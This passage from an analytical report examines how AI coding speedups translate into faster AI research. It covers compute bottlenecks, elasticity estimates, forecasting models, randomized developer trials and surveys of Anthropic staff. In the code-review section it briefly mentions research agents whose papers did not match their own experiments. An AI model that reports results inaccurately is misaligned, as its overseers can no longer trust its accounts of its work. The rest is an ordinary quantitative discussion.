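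Chips can therefore limit research even when σ between coding and other human work is high. Cunningham and colleagues list computing power for experiments as a possible bottleneck, separate from a shortage of human labor. In the laboratory whose chips can run 12 experiments a week, researchers with an uplift of 2.8 might choose better experiments, but they would still run only 12 a week.

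## From faster researchers to faster AI progress: the role of compute

If a laboratory's researchers become 2.8 times as productive but it gets no more chips, its progress will speed up, though probably by a factor of less than 2.8. Calculating the speedup requires an estimate of how much researchers and chips each contribute to progress.

### Greenblatt's conversion

In Redwood Research's essay on Anthropic's 4x figure, Ryan Greenblatt makes the conversion with a single formula:

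software progress = (serial labor acceleration)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

Both inputs are multiples of what the company would have without AI help, so the result is the progress multiplier. This is the Cobb-Douglas case again, with people and chips as the inputs instead of coding and other work.

The exponents add up to 1 because if everyone at a company worked twice as fast and its chips also ran twice as fast, the company would do the same research in half the time. Companies usually get more chips instead of faster ones, but Greenblatt doubts that this makes much difference in practice.

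The split between 0.55 and 0.45 is his own judgment. It implies that a company left with a tenth of its chips would keep 35 percent of its speed, close to the 40 percent that Kokotajlo and Lifland chose after their polls.

If labor becomes 4 times as fast and compute stays the same, software progress becomes about 2.15 times as fast. Greenblatt attributes roughly two thirds of AI progress to software and one third to larger training runs, which faster researchers do not affect. Overall AI progress therefore becomes about 1.75 times as fast (2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3).

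Greenblatt also finds labor exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, and they give quite different results for overall progress:

| Serial labor acceleration | Exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.55 | Exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 (Greenblatt's guess for Anthropic) | 1.09 | 1.18 | 1.24 |
| 2.5 (Kwa's central estimate) | 1.21 | 1.44 | 1.60 |
| 4 (Anthropic's survey) | 1.34 | 1.76 | 2.09 |
| Needed to double overall progress | 21 | 5.3 | 3.7 |

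The last row matters because Anthropic treats a doubling of overall progress as a threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company estimated that reaching it would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed, or about 40x. Greenblatt is very skeptical of that estimate. With his central exponent, 40x labor would make overall progress 5.4 times as fast, and even with an exponent of 0.3, progress would more than double in speed.

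Anthropic's estimate is easier to defend if software accounts for a smaller share of progress. If that share is one half, Kokotajlo and Lifland's figure, software progress would have to triple for overall progress to double. At an exponent of 0.3, that would take 39x labor. The estimate could also be right if the survey's 4x was not serial labor acceleration. Ten times Greenblatt's guess of 1.55 is 15.5, which would double overall progress at an exponent of 0.33. Greenblatt asked Anthropic to publish the model behind its estimate or let outsiders review it.

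Company budgets provide a rough check on the exponents. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company spends its money where it helps research most, the share it spends on each input reflects how strongly research responds to that input. They cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training AI models, which suggests a labor exponent of about one third.

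But spending more on salaries adds researchers without making each one faster. Suppose that quadrupling the number of researchers helps only as much as doubling their speed. An exponent of 0.5 for speed then corresponds to 0.25 for headcount. If the exponent for compute is 0.5, headcount accounts for a third of the sum of the two exponents. The same budget therefore fits a speed exponent of 0.5, close to Greenblatt's 0.55. However, the cost of training models is not the same as a company's whole research budget, so this check cannot rule out much of his range.

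### The AI Futures Model

Greenblatt's formula has no ceiling, so enough extra labor could produce any speedup, even on today's chips. He uses it for increases of less than about 30 times and thinks it might fail beyond that. The AI Futures Model, which replaced AI 2027's estimates in December 2025, does have a ceiling. It calculates the speed of research in five steps:

1. **Coding labor.** As AI improves, it can do a larger share of coding tasks, and human coders move to the rest. The tasks are poor substitutes for one another (σ is about one third), so the ones AI can't do hold back the others.
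2. **Parallel labor.** The model takes the square root of total coding labor. Four times as many coders therefore count as coders who work twice as fast.
3. **Experiment throughput.** A CES function combines coding with experiment compute, using a σ of about 0.87. Extra chips also have diminishing returns, so ten times as many count as only 4.5 times as many.
4. **Research taste.** The model multiplies throughput by the quality of the researchers' choices. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much value from experiments as the median researcher does. AIs replace the people whose taste they surpass.
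5. **Diminishing returns.** Throughput times taste gives research effort, which makes software more efficient. Each further improvement takes more effort than the last.

The ceiling comes from the third step. With coding and chips measured as multiples of their level without AI, after the discounts for parallel work, the CES function is

throughput = [a × chips^(−0.155) + (1 − a) × coding^(−0.155)]^(−1/0.155)

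where a is the weight on compute. As coding increases without limit, the second term shrinks to zero. If the company gets no more chips, throughput then approaches a^(−1/0.155). Lifland has said that unlimited coding would speed up research about 15-fold, which implies that a is about 0.66.

Suppose AI can do 90 percent of coding tasks and supplies as much labor for them as the company can use. The human coders concentrate on the remaining 10 percent, so each of those tasks gets ten times as much labor as before. With σ at one third, total coding labor rises by a factor of 0.1^(−1.5), or 32. The square root of that factor is 5.6, and the formula then gives a throughput of only 1.7.

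| Coding tasks left to people | Coding labor | After the parallel discount | Experiment throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 32 | 5.6 | 1.7 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 32 | 2.7 |
| 0.1% | 32,000 | 180 | 3.9 |
| None, with unlimited AI labor | No limit | No limit | 15 |

These figures combine the model's median parameters and are probably too high, because a real company would have to run its AI coders on a limited number of chips.

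Throughput stays far below the ceiling of 15 for any coding speedup a company is likely to see soon. Coding would have to be about 19,000 times as fast for throughput to reach even half the ceiling. The ceiling is also very uncertain, with a 90 percent range from 2 to 201.

A company could roughly double the ceiling by tripling its chips, even after the discount. Better taste in choosing experiments increases progress without more chips, because it multiplies throughput instead of entering the CES function. If people still did 1 percent of coding tasks and every experiment was as well chosen as a 99.9th-percentile researcher's, research would go 10 times as fast as with median researchers and no AI.

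The AI Futures Model and Greenblatt's formula give similar estimates for a loss of compute. A company with a tenth of its compute would keep 36 percent of its speed under the model and 35 percent under the formula. The estimates differ more for faster labor. If labor became 32 times as fast, Greenblatt's formula would give a progress multiplier of 6.7, compared with the 2.7 in the table.

Part of this gap arises because Greenblatt's labor input covers everything the staff do, including choosing experiments, whereas the CES function covers only coding. Greenblatt describes his formula as a simplified version of the model with somewhat different constants. As he understands it, doubling overall progress would take about 8x serial labor acceleration in the model, compared with 5.3x in his formula.

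### Smaller speedups before coding is automated

AI 2027 predicted much more help from AI in the years before a superhuman coder. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* explains that the old forecast interpolated the speedup for those years. It assumed that an AI halfway to a superhuman coder, measured by the logarithm of effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms), would give half of the final speedup, also on a logarithmic scale. For example, if the speedup multiplier rises from 1 to 5, it is about 2.2 at the halfway point.

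The new model gives much lower speedups from early automation, because people still have to do the remaining coding tasks and the chips limit what extra code can achieve. The table shows a gain of only 1.2 when AI does half of the coding tasks, though this is not directly comparable to the old model's figure for the halfway point in effective compute. About half of the difference between the two models' early speedups came from a bug in the old interpolation, and the rest from a deliberate change of method.

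The old forecast also left out diminishing returns. It implicitly assumed that if AI permanently doubled research effort, software efficiency would keep growing twice as fast. In the new model, growth slows again as improvements become harder to find, unless research effort keeps rising.

With Lifland's median parameters, these and other changes moved the arrival of a superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031:

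| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller speedups before a superhuman coder, and diminishing returns | 2 years |
| Experiment compute included as an input | 1 year |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Other changes to parameters | 1 year |

Most of this delay comes from corrections to the method. Lifland and Kokotajlo say that improvements in modeling changed their views more than new evidence about AI did.

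Both adjust the model's output for what it leaves out. Lifland thinks a shortage of data could delay coding automation. But he also expects that once companies have vast amounts of AI labor, they will choose research that needs fewer chips. The model does not include this shift, which is one reason he expects faster progress after coding is automated than the model predicts.

### How uplift enters the forecasts

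The AI Futures team sets one of the model's parameters so that the model reproduces their estimate of how much AI speeds up coding today. A higher estimate therefore changes the forecast for every later year.

Kokotajlo would prefer to rely even more on uplift. In December 2025 he wrote that a high-quality study of coding uplift every six months would give him a better trend to extrapolate than the model's trend in the length of tasks AI can complete. He planned to redo at least the model's parameters once he had such a trend. His forecast of August 2026 still relied on the informal coding speedup of 2.

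High uplift would matter because research would already be going faster and because AI would probably be closer to automating coding than forecasters had thought. Greenblatt forecast fully automated coding in four years, or in 1.3 years if the serial speedup were truly 4x. He explained that nearly all of this difference would come from learning that AI was further along than he had realized. Making overall progress 1.75 times as fast would by itself shorten the four years only to about 2.3.

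A forecaster who treats uplift only as a multiplier on research speed would miss most of this effect. But the inference also depends on measuring uplift accurately. If AI helps mainly with low-value code, a large reported uplift would make full automation look closer than it is.

### Estimating σ from company spending

The AI Futures Model's σ of 0.87 for coding and compute is a judgment. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from how AI companies divided their spending between people and chips.

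Their method relies on prices. Computing power has become much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries, so a company minimizing its research costs should use more of it per employee. How much more depends on how well computing power can replace researchers. If salaries double relative to the price of computing power, compute per employee should stay the same when σ is 0, double when σ is 1, and rise about sixfold when σ is 2.58.

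Whitfill and Wu collected figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, covering 27 company-years between 2014 and 2024. They took headcounts from a business database, salaries from financial statements and job postings, chip prices from rental rates, and training compute from Epoch AI's estimates. They assumed that AI did no research work before 2025.

In the baseline version, the estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labor (σ) was 2.58, which makes them good substitutes. Compute per employee had risen proportionally more than the price of compute had fallen relative to that of labor.

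The second version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs. Computing power became cheaper, but those runs grew so much that the cost of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than salaries. Whitfill and Wu replaced the amount of compute with the number of such experiments a company could run, and estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, faster researchers would not help without more near-frontier experiments.

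The two results differ greatly. The table below weights labor and compute equally and keeps the number of chips fixed. The last row applies to the second version if the number of near-frontier experiments also stays fixed.

| σ | Speed with a tenth of the labor | Speed with ten times the labor | Limit with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (Whitfill and Wu's baseline) | 46% | 4.6 times | None |
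| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 32% | 3.2 times | None |
| 0.87 (AI Futures Model) | 29% | 2.9 times | 88 times |
| 0.5 | 18% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 0 (about Whitfill and Wu's second result) | 10% | No change | No change |

The limit of 88 is higher than the AI Futures Model's 15 only because that model puts more weight on compute. Even with σ fixed, the limit depends heavily on this weight.

The data do not show which version is right, and the figures for research compute are especially weak. According to a news report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company and year. In effect, this assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

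According to the estimate cited earlier, final training runs took only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. That suggests a very different ratio, although the estimate may count different things as research. Getting the ratio wrong would not affect the estimates of σ if it had always been the same, but both could be wrong if it changed as companies grew.

Whitfill and Wu reran the analysis in several ways and describe the results as qualitatively similar. In most of these checks, the second version's estimate stayed close to zero or fell below it. But when they calculated chip prices differently, the baseline estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is not clearly different from 1 and so no longer supports the conclusion that chips and people are good substitutes.

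Experiments inside companies would give better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of labor and experiment compute and comparing what they achieve. Since this would be expensive, they also propose asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If σ were near zero, doubling only one would help very little, but doubling both would help a lot.

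### Slow corporations

Greenblatt and Lifland approached the question in 2025 with a thought experiment about a slow corporation. It has only a week to use as much compute as an ordinary AI company uses in a year, and it has fewer researchers. Anyone who expects it to achieve much less in that week than the ordinary company does in a year must believe that thinking time matters a great deal, even when total compute is the same.

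A company with automated researchers is in the opposite position. If its researchers think 50 times as fast as people, they get about 50 years of thinking for each year of chip time. Greenblatt and Lifland argue that if losing most of its thinking time would cripple a company, gaining this much should help it a great deal. By Greenblatt's formula, if each company has the same number of researchers, the slow corporation produces about 12 percent as much as the ordinary company, and the automated one produces 8.6 times as much as the ordinary company.

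In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers today, or if they worked a tenth as fast. This suggests that a much larger and faster workforce could speed up progress substantially.

The table of σ values shows a weakness in this argument. In the Cobb-Douglas case, ten times as much labor speeds up research by the same factor as a tenth of the labor slows it down. But if σ is 0.5, a tenth of the labor makes research 5.5 times slower, while ten times as much makes it only 1.8 times faster. A skeptic can therefore expect the slow corporation to fail without expecting the automated one to be much faster.

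This reply holds only if today's companies have roughly balanced amounts of labor and compute, so that losing either would hurt but adding only one would help little. That assumption may be reasonable, since companies choose how much to spend on each. Defenders of the thought experiment answer that the balance would be hard to maintain while computing power grows so quickly.

For example, suppose labor and compute were balanced a few years ago, σ is 0.5, and experiment compute has since grown a hundredfold while labor has stayed the same. Labor would now be so scarce that doubling it would almost double the speed of research. If σ is low and chips are the main bottleneck today, they must have been an even worse bottleneck a few years ago. That would mean adding researchers then would have been almost useless, which defenders find implausible.

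The skeptic can avoid this problem by assuming that experiments must grow along with the largest training runs. A hundred times as many chips would then not increase the number of useful experiments, and the balance could last. Whitfill and Wu make the same assumption in their second version, so both disputes depend on whether small experiments can show what will work at full scale.

### Whether chips become a bottleneck early or late

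Tom Davidson of Forethought argued in 2025 that a shortage of compute would probably slow an AI-driven acceleration only in its later stages. Estimates of σ from the wider economy are often below 1, which would imply a low ceiling on progress if they applied to AI research. But Davidson thought they were a poor guide, because labor in AI research could increase far more than it did in the cases economists have studied.

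He also expected, much as AI 2027 does, that companies with few chips would adapt by running smaller and better-chosen experiments. A factory that is short of machines usually has fewer ways to use people instead.

A value of σ only slightly below 1 would support Davidson's conclusion. At 0.87 and with equal weights, ten times the labor gives 2.9 times the speed, almost as much as the 3.2 in the Cobb-Douglas case. The difference becomes large only with much more labor. At 0.5, by contrast, a tenfold increase in labor would already produce most of the possible gain.

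Chan, Davidson and colleagues call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed and say more data are needed to settle the question. Researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works at ever larger scales, but they can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, and further research could improve their methods for doing so.

Training runs would still cause delays even if small experiments were enough to find good ideas. Chan and colleagues note that these runs can take three months or more. Greenblatt's formula has no separate input for this delay, so it could overstate how quickly large labor gains would produce better models. Companies can avoid some of the delay by repeatedly improving a model after its main training run, but nobody knows how far this can go.

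The dispute makes less difference for the gains that researchers report today. If labor is 1.55 times as fast, the equal-weight formula gives progress 1.24 times as fast in the Cobb-Douglas case and 1.22 times as fast at a σ of 0.5. A σ close to zero would still remove nearly all of the gain, but otherwise the weights on labor and compute matter more than σ until speedups become much larger.

### A faster pace or a rising one

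A constant progress multiplier of 2 would not make progress accelerate indefinitely, because later improvements would be harder to find. With fixed chips and staff, progress would keep accelerating only if each improvement in AI increased research effort by more than enough to offset the added difficulty. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this requires at least 15 percent more research effort for each point that AI gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Even if they take Anthropic's 4x at face value and spread it over the 16 points that models had gained since February 2025, they get only about 9 percent per point.

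The true figure is probably lower, because the 4x describes labor, and research effort also depends on compute. Converting the 4x with Greenblatt's formula gives about 5 percent per point, while starting from his guess of 1.55x gives 1.5 percent. Cunningham and colleagues think the return is rising, so these averages could understate what the newest models contribute. In a note published by METR (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

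*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two ways AI can increase research effort. AI can become capable of more research tasks, or a given number of chips can supply more AI labor for the tasks AI already does. Both have to improve quickly enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. On a scale where each must exceed 1, Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for the labor per chip.

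Both conditions held in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations, but the inputs are too uncertain to treat this as a probability. The calculation also leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments. An AI company could meet both conditions and still have far more researchers than its chips could keep busy.

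## How much of a stage's speedup reaches finished work: the measurements

Since 2025, AI companies and outside researchers have published measurements that could replace some of the guesses about stage multipliers. The figures range from 52 for one optimization task to 0.84 for experienced programmers in a randomized trial, who worked more slowly with AI than without it. Part of this spread is because the studies used different AI models. They also measured different things, and gains are usually smaller for a finished product than for a single task.

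### Single tasks

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The new code must pass the same correctness checks as the old. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026.

The 52 measures how many times faster the code runs, so it cannot serve as a stage multiplier. A stage multiplier would compare how long Claude and a person take to reach the same result. Anthropic gives only the person's time, which is four to eight hours for a skilled researcher to make the code 4 times faster. Anthropic also warns that the gain depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and that nobody should expect the same gain in real training runs. The test shows rapid improvement from one model to the next at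 a task with a fixed goal and a clear score, but it doesn't cover deciding what to optimize.

Anthropic also describes a case that does compare working times. A routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude a short description and access to the cluster. In about two hours, Claude found the setting responsible and confirmed a fix, work that would normally have taken two to three days. Assuming eight-hour days, that is a speedup of 8 to 12 times.

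Anthropic chose this case as an example of success. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude's success rate was 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged each session and counted it as a success only if it needed no corrections.

Failures can greatly reduce the average speedup. Suppose a task takes an engineer 20 hours by hand and Claude 2 hours, and the engineer does the whole task by hand whenever Claude fails. At a success rate of 76 percent, the average time is 2 + 0.24 × 20 = 6.8 hours, so the average speedup is 2.9 rather than 10. The real loss may be smaller, because a session that needs a correction can still save time. However, checking Claude's work would add time.

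### Randomized trials with programmers

A trial that randomly decides when people may use AI avoids the problem of handpicked successes. METR ran one between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced software engineers, as Fortune reported. The engineers listed tasks from their own open-source projects in advance, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task.

The tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. The developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster, so they overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.4.

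The AI tools in that trial are now well out of date. In August 2025, METR started a second trial, in which 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

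Both confidence intervals from the second trial include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference. METR considers the data unreliable and thinks the true speedup was probably higher. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably led more developers to decline.

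Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers who did take part told METR that they had held back the tasks where AI would have helped most. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take 10 hours each with or without AI, and two that take 20 hours each by hand but 2 hours each with AI. All ten would take 120 hours by hand and 84 with AI, a speedup of 1.43. If the developer submitted only the first eight to the trial, the trial would show no speedup.

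Some developers were also less likely to finish a submitted task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of their no-AI tasks. Developers who worked on something else while an AI agent ran found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. This would prevent developers from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part, and the trial would be less able to detect small effects.

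### Estimates without a comparison group

Researchers who cannot forbid the use of AI can estimate how long the same work would have taken without it. METR (2026) did this using records of seven of its technical staff's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, in January 2026. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5x to about 13x. The researcher responsible called these figures a soft upper bound and thought the staff's real productivity gains were substantially lower.

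A large speedup on some tasks can have a modest effect on a whole week's work. If someone using AI spends a tenth of the week on tasks that it makes 13 times faster, the same work would have taken 2.2 weeks without AI (0.9 + 0.1 × 13). A 2.2-fold speedup is too high an estimate if some of those tasks were hardly worth doing.

Epoch AI used language models to estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would have taken to write the code that 41 core contributors produced for OpenAI's public Codex project. By these estimates, the contributors did more than 24 hours' worth of work on 8 percent of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 percent a year earlier. These exceptional days are weak evidence about the average day, and Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper limit on the time saved.

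Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they were creating because of AI, rather than how much faster they were working. The respondents included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. The median reported gain in value was 1.4 to 2 times (METR, *Featured Research*). METR doubts that the true gain was that large.

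Asking respondents about value probably excludes most of the time saved on unimportant extras, such as an interactive dashboard that nobody would have built by hand. But they still have to imagine what they would have achieved without AI, and the developers in METR's first trial misjudged their speed even on tasks they had just finished.

### From lines of code to released software

The largest study of how coding gains affect finished products is *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026). It combined public GitHub records with Microsoft's internal data on more than 100,000 developers. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from one year earlier, when fewer people used AI.

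The data cover three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as a developer types. "Sync agents" edit files and run code while the developer supervises, and "async agents" carry out an assigned task on their own and submit the result for review.

Demirer and colleagues tracked six layers of output. Lines of code make up files, and developers save related changes as a commit. Commits go into pull requests, which go into projects, and developers eventually package a project as a numbered release. Below are the measured effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, as multiples of earlier output:

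| Layer | Autocomplete | Sync agents | All three generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 3.3 | 8.4 | 17.3 |
| Files | 1.5 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Commits | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Projects | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

With all three generations, developers make 180 percent more commits but only 30 percent more releases. These totals, in the last column, are the sums of the percentage gains from each generation. The total for releases includes no gain from async agents, because Demirer and colleagues could not measure one. If async agents indirectly help developers release more software, 30 percent is too low.

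The release figure also varies by tool. Developers who adopted Claude Code made 29 percent more releases, while releases barely changed among those who adopted OpenAI's Codex or GitHub's sync agent. Demirer and colleagues suggest that Claude Code may attract more sophisticated programmers, so the tools may not be the cause of the difference.

People might also adopt AI just when they are about to become busier. Demirer and colleagues tested for this with two tools that don't use AI, a paid GitHub subscription and Docker, which packages software. Commits rose sharply after developers adopted either one, but the long-run gain was zero for the subscription and 23 percent for Docker. The long-run gain from sync agents was 109 percent, so busier periods are unlikely to explain most of it.

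The top and bottom rows of the table both have measurement problems. Wordy AI code inflates the figure in the top row. In the bottom row, a release with ten new features counts the same as a release with one, so the number of releases could understate how much new software people get.

### A model of the losses between layers

To explain the pattern, Demirer and colleagues used a CES function at each layer. It combines the output of the layer below with the human effort needed to turn that output into something larger. If the layer below produces G times as much and human effort stays the same, the layer's own output rises by the factor

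[θ G^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

θ measures how strongly a layer responds to small increases in the output below it, and σ measures how easily that output can replace human effort. The autocomplete results fit best with θ at about 0.75 and σ at about 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3.

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. Putting this into the formula gives a gain of 1.55 for files, close to the measured 1.51. The 1.55 then becomes the input for commits, and so on up to releases. The same calculation can show what would happen if code became unlimited but AI gave no help at later layers:

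| Layer | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, model | Unlimited code, model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 1.51 | 1.55 | 1.59 |
| Commits | 1.36 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| Pull requests | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.20 |
| Projects | 1.14 | 1.13 | 1.14 |
| Releases | 1.10 | 1.09 | 1.09 |

In this model, unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9 percent, hardly more than autocomplete did. Sync agents raised releases by 20 percent, probably because they also help with later work, such as summarizing changes for a reviewer. The model's limit of about 9 percent therefore applies to AI that only writes code faster, not to AI that helps at every stage.

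The model also keeps human effort at each layer fixed, so developers who save time on coding cannot spend it on testing or review. A company that moved its programmers to those stages should gain more than 9 percent. Kwa's researchers can shift their time, which is one reason his argument that σ is at least 0.5 between coding and other research work does not contradict the σ of 0.25. Demirer and colleagues also assumed that θ and σ are the same at every layer, and they call the model highly stylized.

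The amount of new software can also rise without a rise in its use. Apple's App Store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. But total usage of new apps in their first three months did not rise, in Apple's store or in the Android and Chrome stores. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 percent. The new apps may be worse, or people may have had too little time to find them.

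### Code review at a company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one mid-sized business-software company for 28 months. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI coding tools and did not limit their use.

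By April 2026, active developers were submitting an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early-2025 average of 21.2. He and colleagues also compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, adjusting for changes that affected all developers in the same month. Their main estimate is that adopting AI multiplied output by 1.46. Output rose about 12 percent when developers first used AI, and the rest of the gain grew with use.

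Even 1.46 is uncertain, because developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it. Two other statistical methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI, gave average gains of 14 and 18 percent. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows over time. Projects from before 2022 gained only 12 percent, which could be chance, while newer ones gained 44 percent.

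The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold because it also had more active developers. The number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The company dealt with this mainly by using automated review:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
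| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These shares imply that pull requests with a written human comment rose from about 8 to about 9 per developer each month. So human reviewers examined only slightly more code in detail, even though developers produced twice as many pull requests.

If the company had required a written human comment on every change, it could not have doubled its output without many more reviewers. It avoided the bottleneck by relaxing the requirement, so the faster process no longer did quite the same job. The same was true of the research agents whose papers did not match their own experiments.

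He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The company did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. However, these measures can miss defects that appear later and code that becomes hard to maintain.

The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the increase in pull requests does not look like an attempt to reach the target by splitting work into smaller pieces. But the data do not show how much the extra code achieved. Spending on Claude Code per pull request also rose more than tenfold between July 2025 and April 2026.

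AI review may not remove the bottleneck at other companies. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), people who used AI for review were no less likely to struggle with the volume of code than those who didn't. Interviews suggested that a heavy review load may lead people to adopt AI, so the survey cannot show whether AI review helps.

These studies cover open-source developers and an ordinary software firm, and AI laboratories may have different bottlenecks. A researcher can run a short experimental script without anyone reviewing it, but then has to wait for chips, which few software firms need for research. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck there too. It now has Claude check every proposed code change, and found that such checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's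 website.

### What Anthropic's staff report

The main public evidence about AI laboratories is what their staff report. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* collects results from Anthropic's surveys. In February 2026, researchers estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 made them 2 times as productive at the median and 2.5 times on average. For Mythos Preview, released about two months later, the geometric mean was 4 times.

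In a March 2026 poll of 130 employees on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude entirely new side projects, though respondents could still count unnecessary charts and tests within a project. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

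Redwood Research complained about the lack of information before Anthropic gave these details. In the essay, Greenblatt asked for the exact question and how long people had spent answering it. He would rather hear from employees who understand the different kinds of uplift than from a representative sample, and suggested that an outside organization run the survey.

Greenblatt guessed 1.55 for Anthropic's labor as a whole and about 1.75 for research engineering alone. He also thought well-informed employees would give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. He offered no measurements to support these guesses, so they do not show that the survey was wrong.

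If Greenblatt's 1.55 is right, the survey overstated the gain from Mythos Preview by a factor of about 2.6. Correcting the February survey's median of 2 for the same error would give about 0.8, which would mean that Opus 4.6 slowed Anthropic's researchers down. If Opus 4.6 actually sped them up, then either the error grew between the surveys or 1.55 is too low. The error could have grown because the questions or respondents were different.

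Employees can also change their answers when questioned. Todd describes another survey, in which one of 18 researchers thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four more gave it a 50 percent chance of doing so after three months of work on the surrounding software. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers further with the respondents.

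Anthropic's April 2026 assessment of Mythos Preview, quoted by Kwa, puts the acceleration "well short of" a sustained doubling of overall progress caused by AI. Anthropic does not claim that its research as a whole goes 4 times faster. The assessment is consistent with a large gain in labor that speeds up overall progress by much less. Anthropic also found that the acceleration came mainly from carrying out engineering work and less from research judgment.

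As part of this assessment, Anthropic argued that even if AI had sped up its recent progress, earlier and weaker models would have been responsible, so the speedup would not show that Mythos Preview itself was causing a large acceleration. Greenblatt disagreed, arguing that if weaker models had sped up research a great deal, a stronger one should speed it up even more.

### Why people overstate the gain

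People may think mainly of the tasks where AI helped most. Someone who remembers finishing a two-day job in an hour may forget the meetings and failed attempts in the same week. People may also count work they would never have done by hand, such as Cunningham's daily literature reviews.

The second explanation does not fit METR's first trial, because developers chose their tasks before they knew whether they could use AI. They misjudged their speed. Kwa attributes part of the result to their inexperience with AI, which would not apply to Anthropic's staff. It would therefore be unwise to correct Anthropic's 4 to about 2.9 by dividing it by the trial's error of 1.4.

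Selection can distort surveys too. Todd thinks the people who use AI most are also the most likely to answer Anthropic's surveys, which would raise the reported average. In METR's second trial, the most enthusiastic AI users tended to drop out, which lowered the measured gain. The true gain may therefore lie between the survey and trial estimates, though people at AI laboratories may also benefit more than the open-source developers in the trials.

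### Tests of research judgment

Coding gains matter less if people still have to choose every experiment. To test how well models make such choices, Anthropic examined 129 moments from early 2026 when one of its researchers, working with Claude, had followed an unhelpful lead. It gave AI models the work up to that point and asked them to propose the next step. A separate copy of Claude, given the session's outcome, compared their proposals with what the researcher had done. It rated Opus 4.5's proposal better 51 percent of the time and Mythos Preview's 64 percent.

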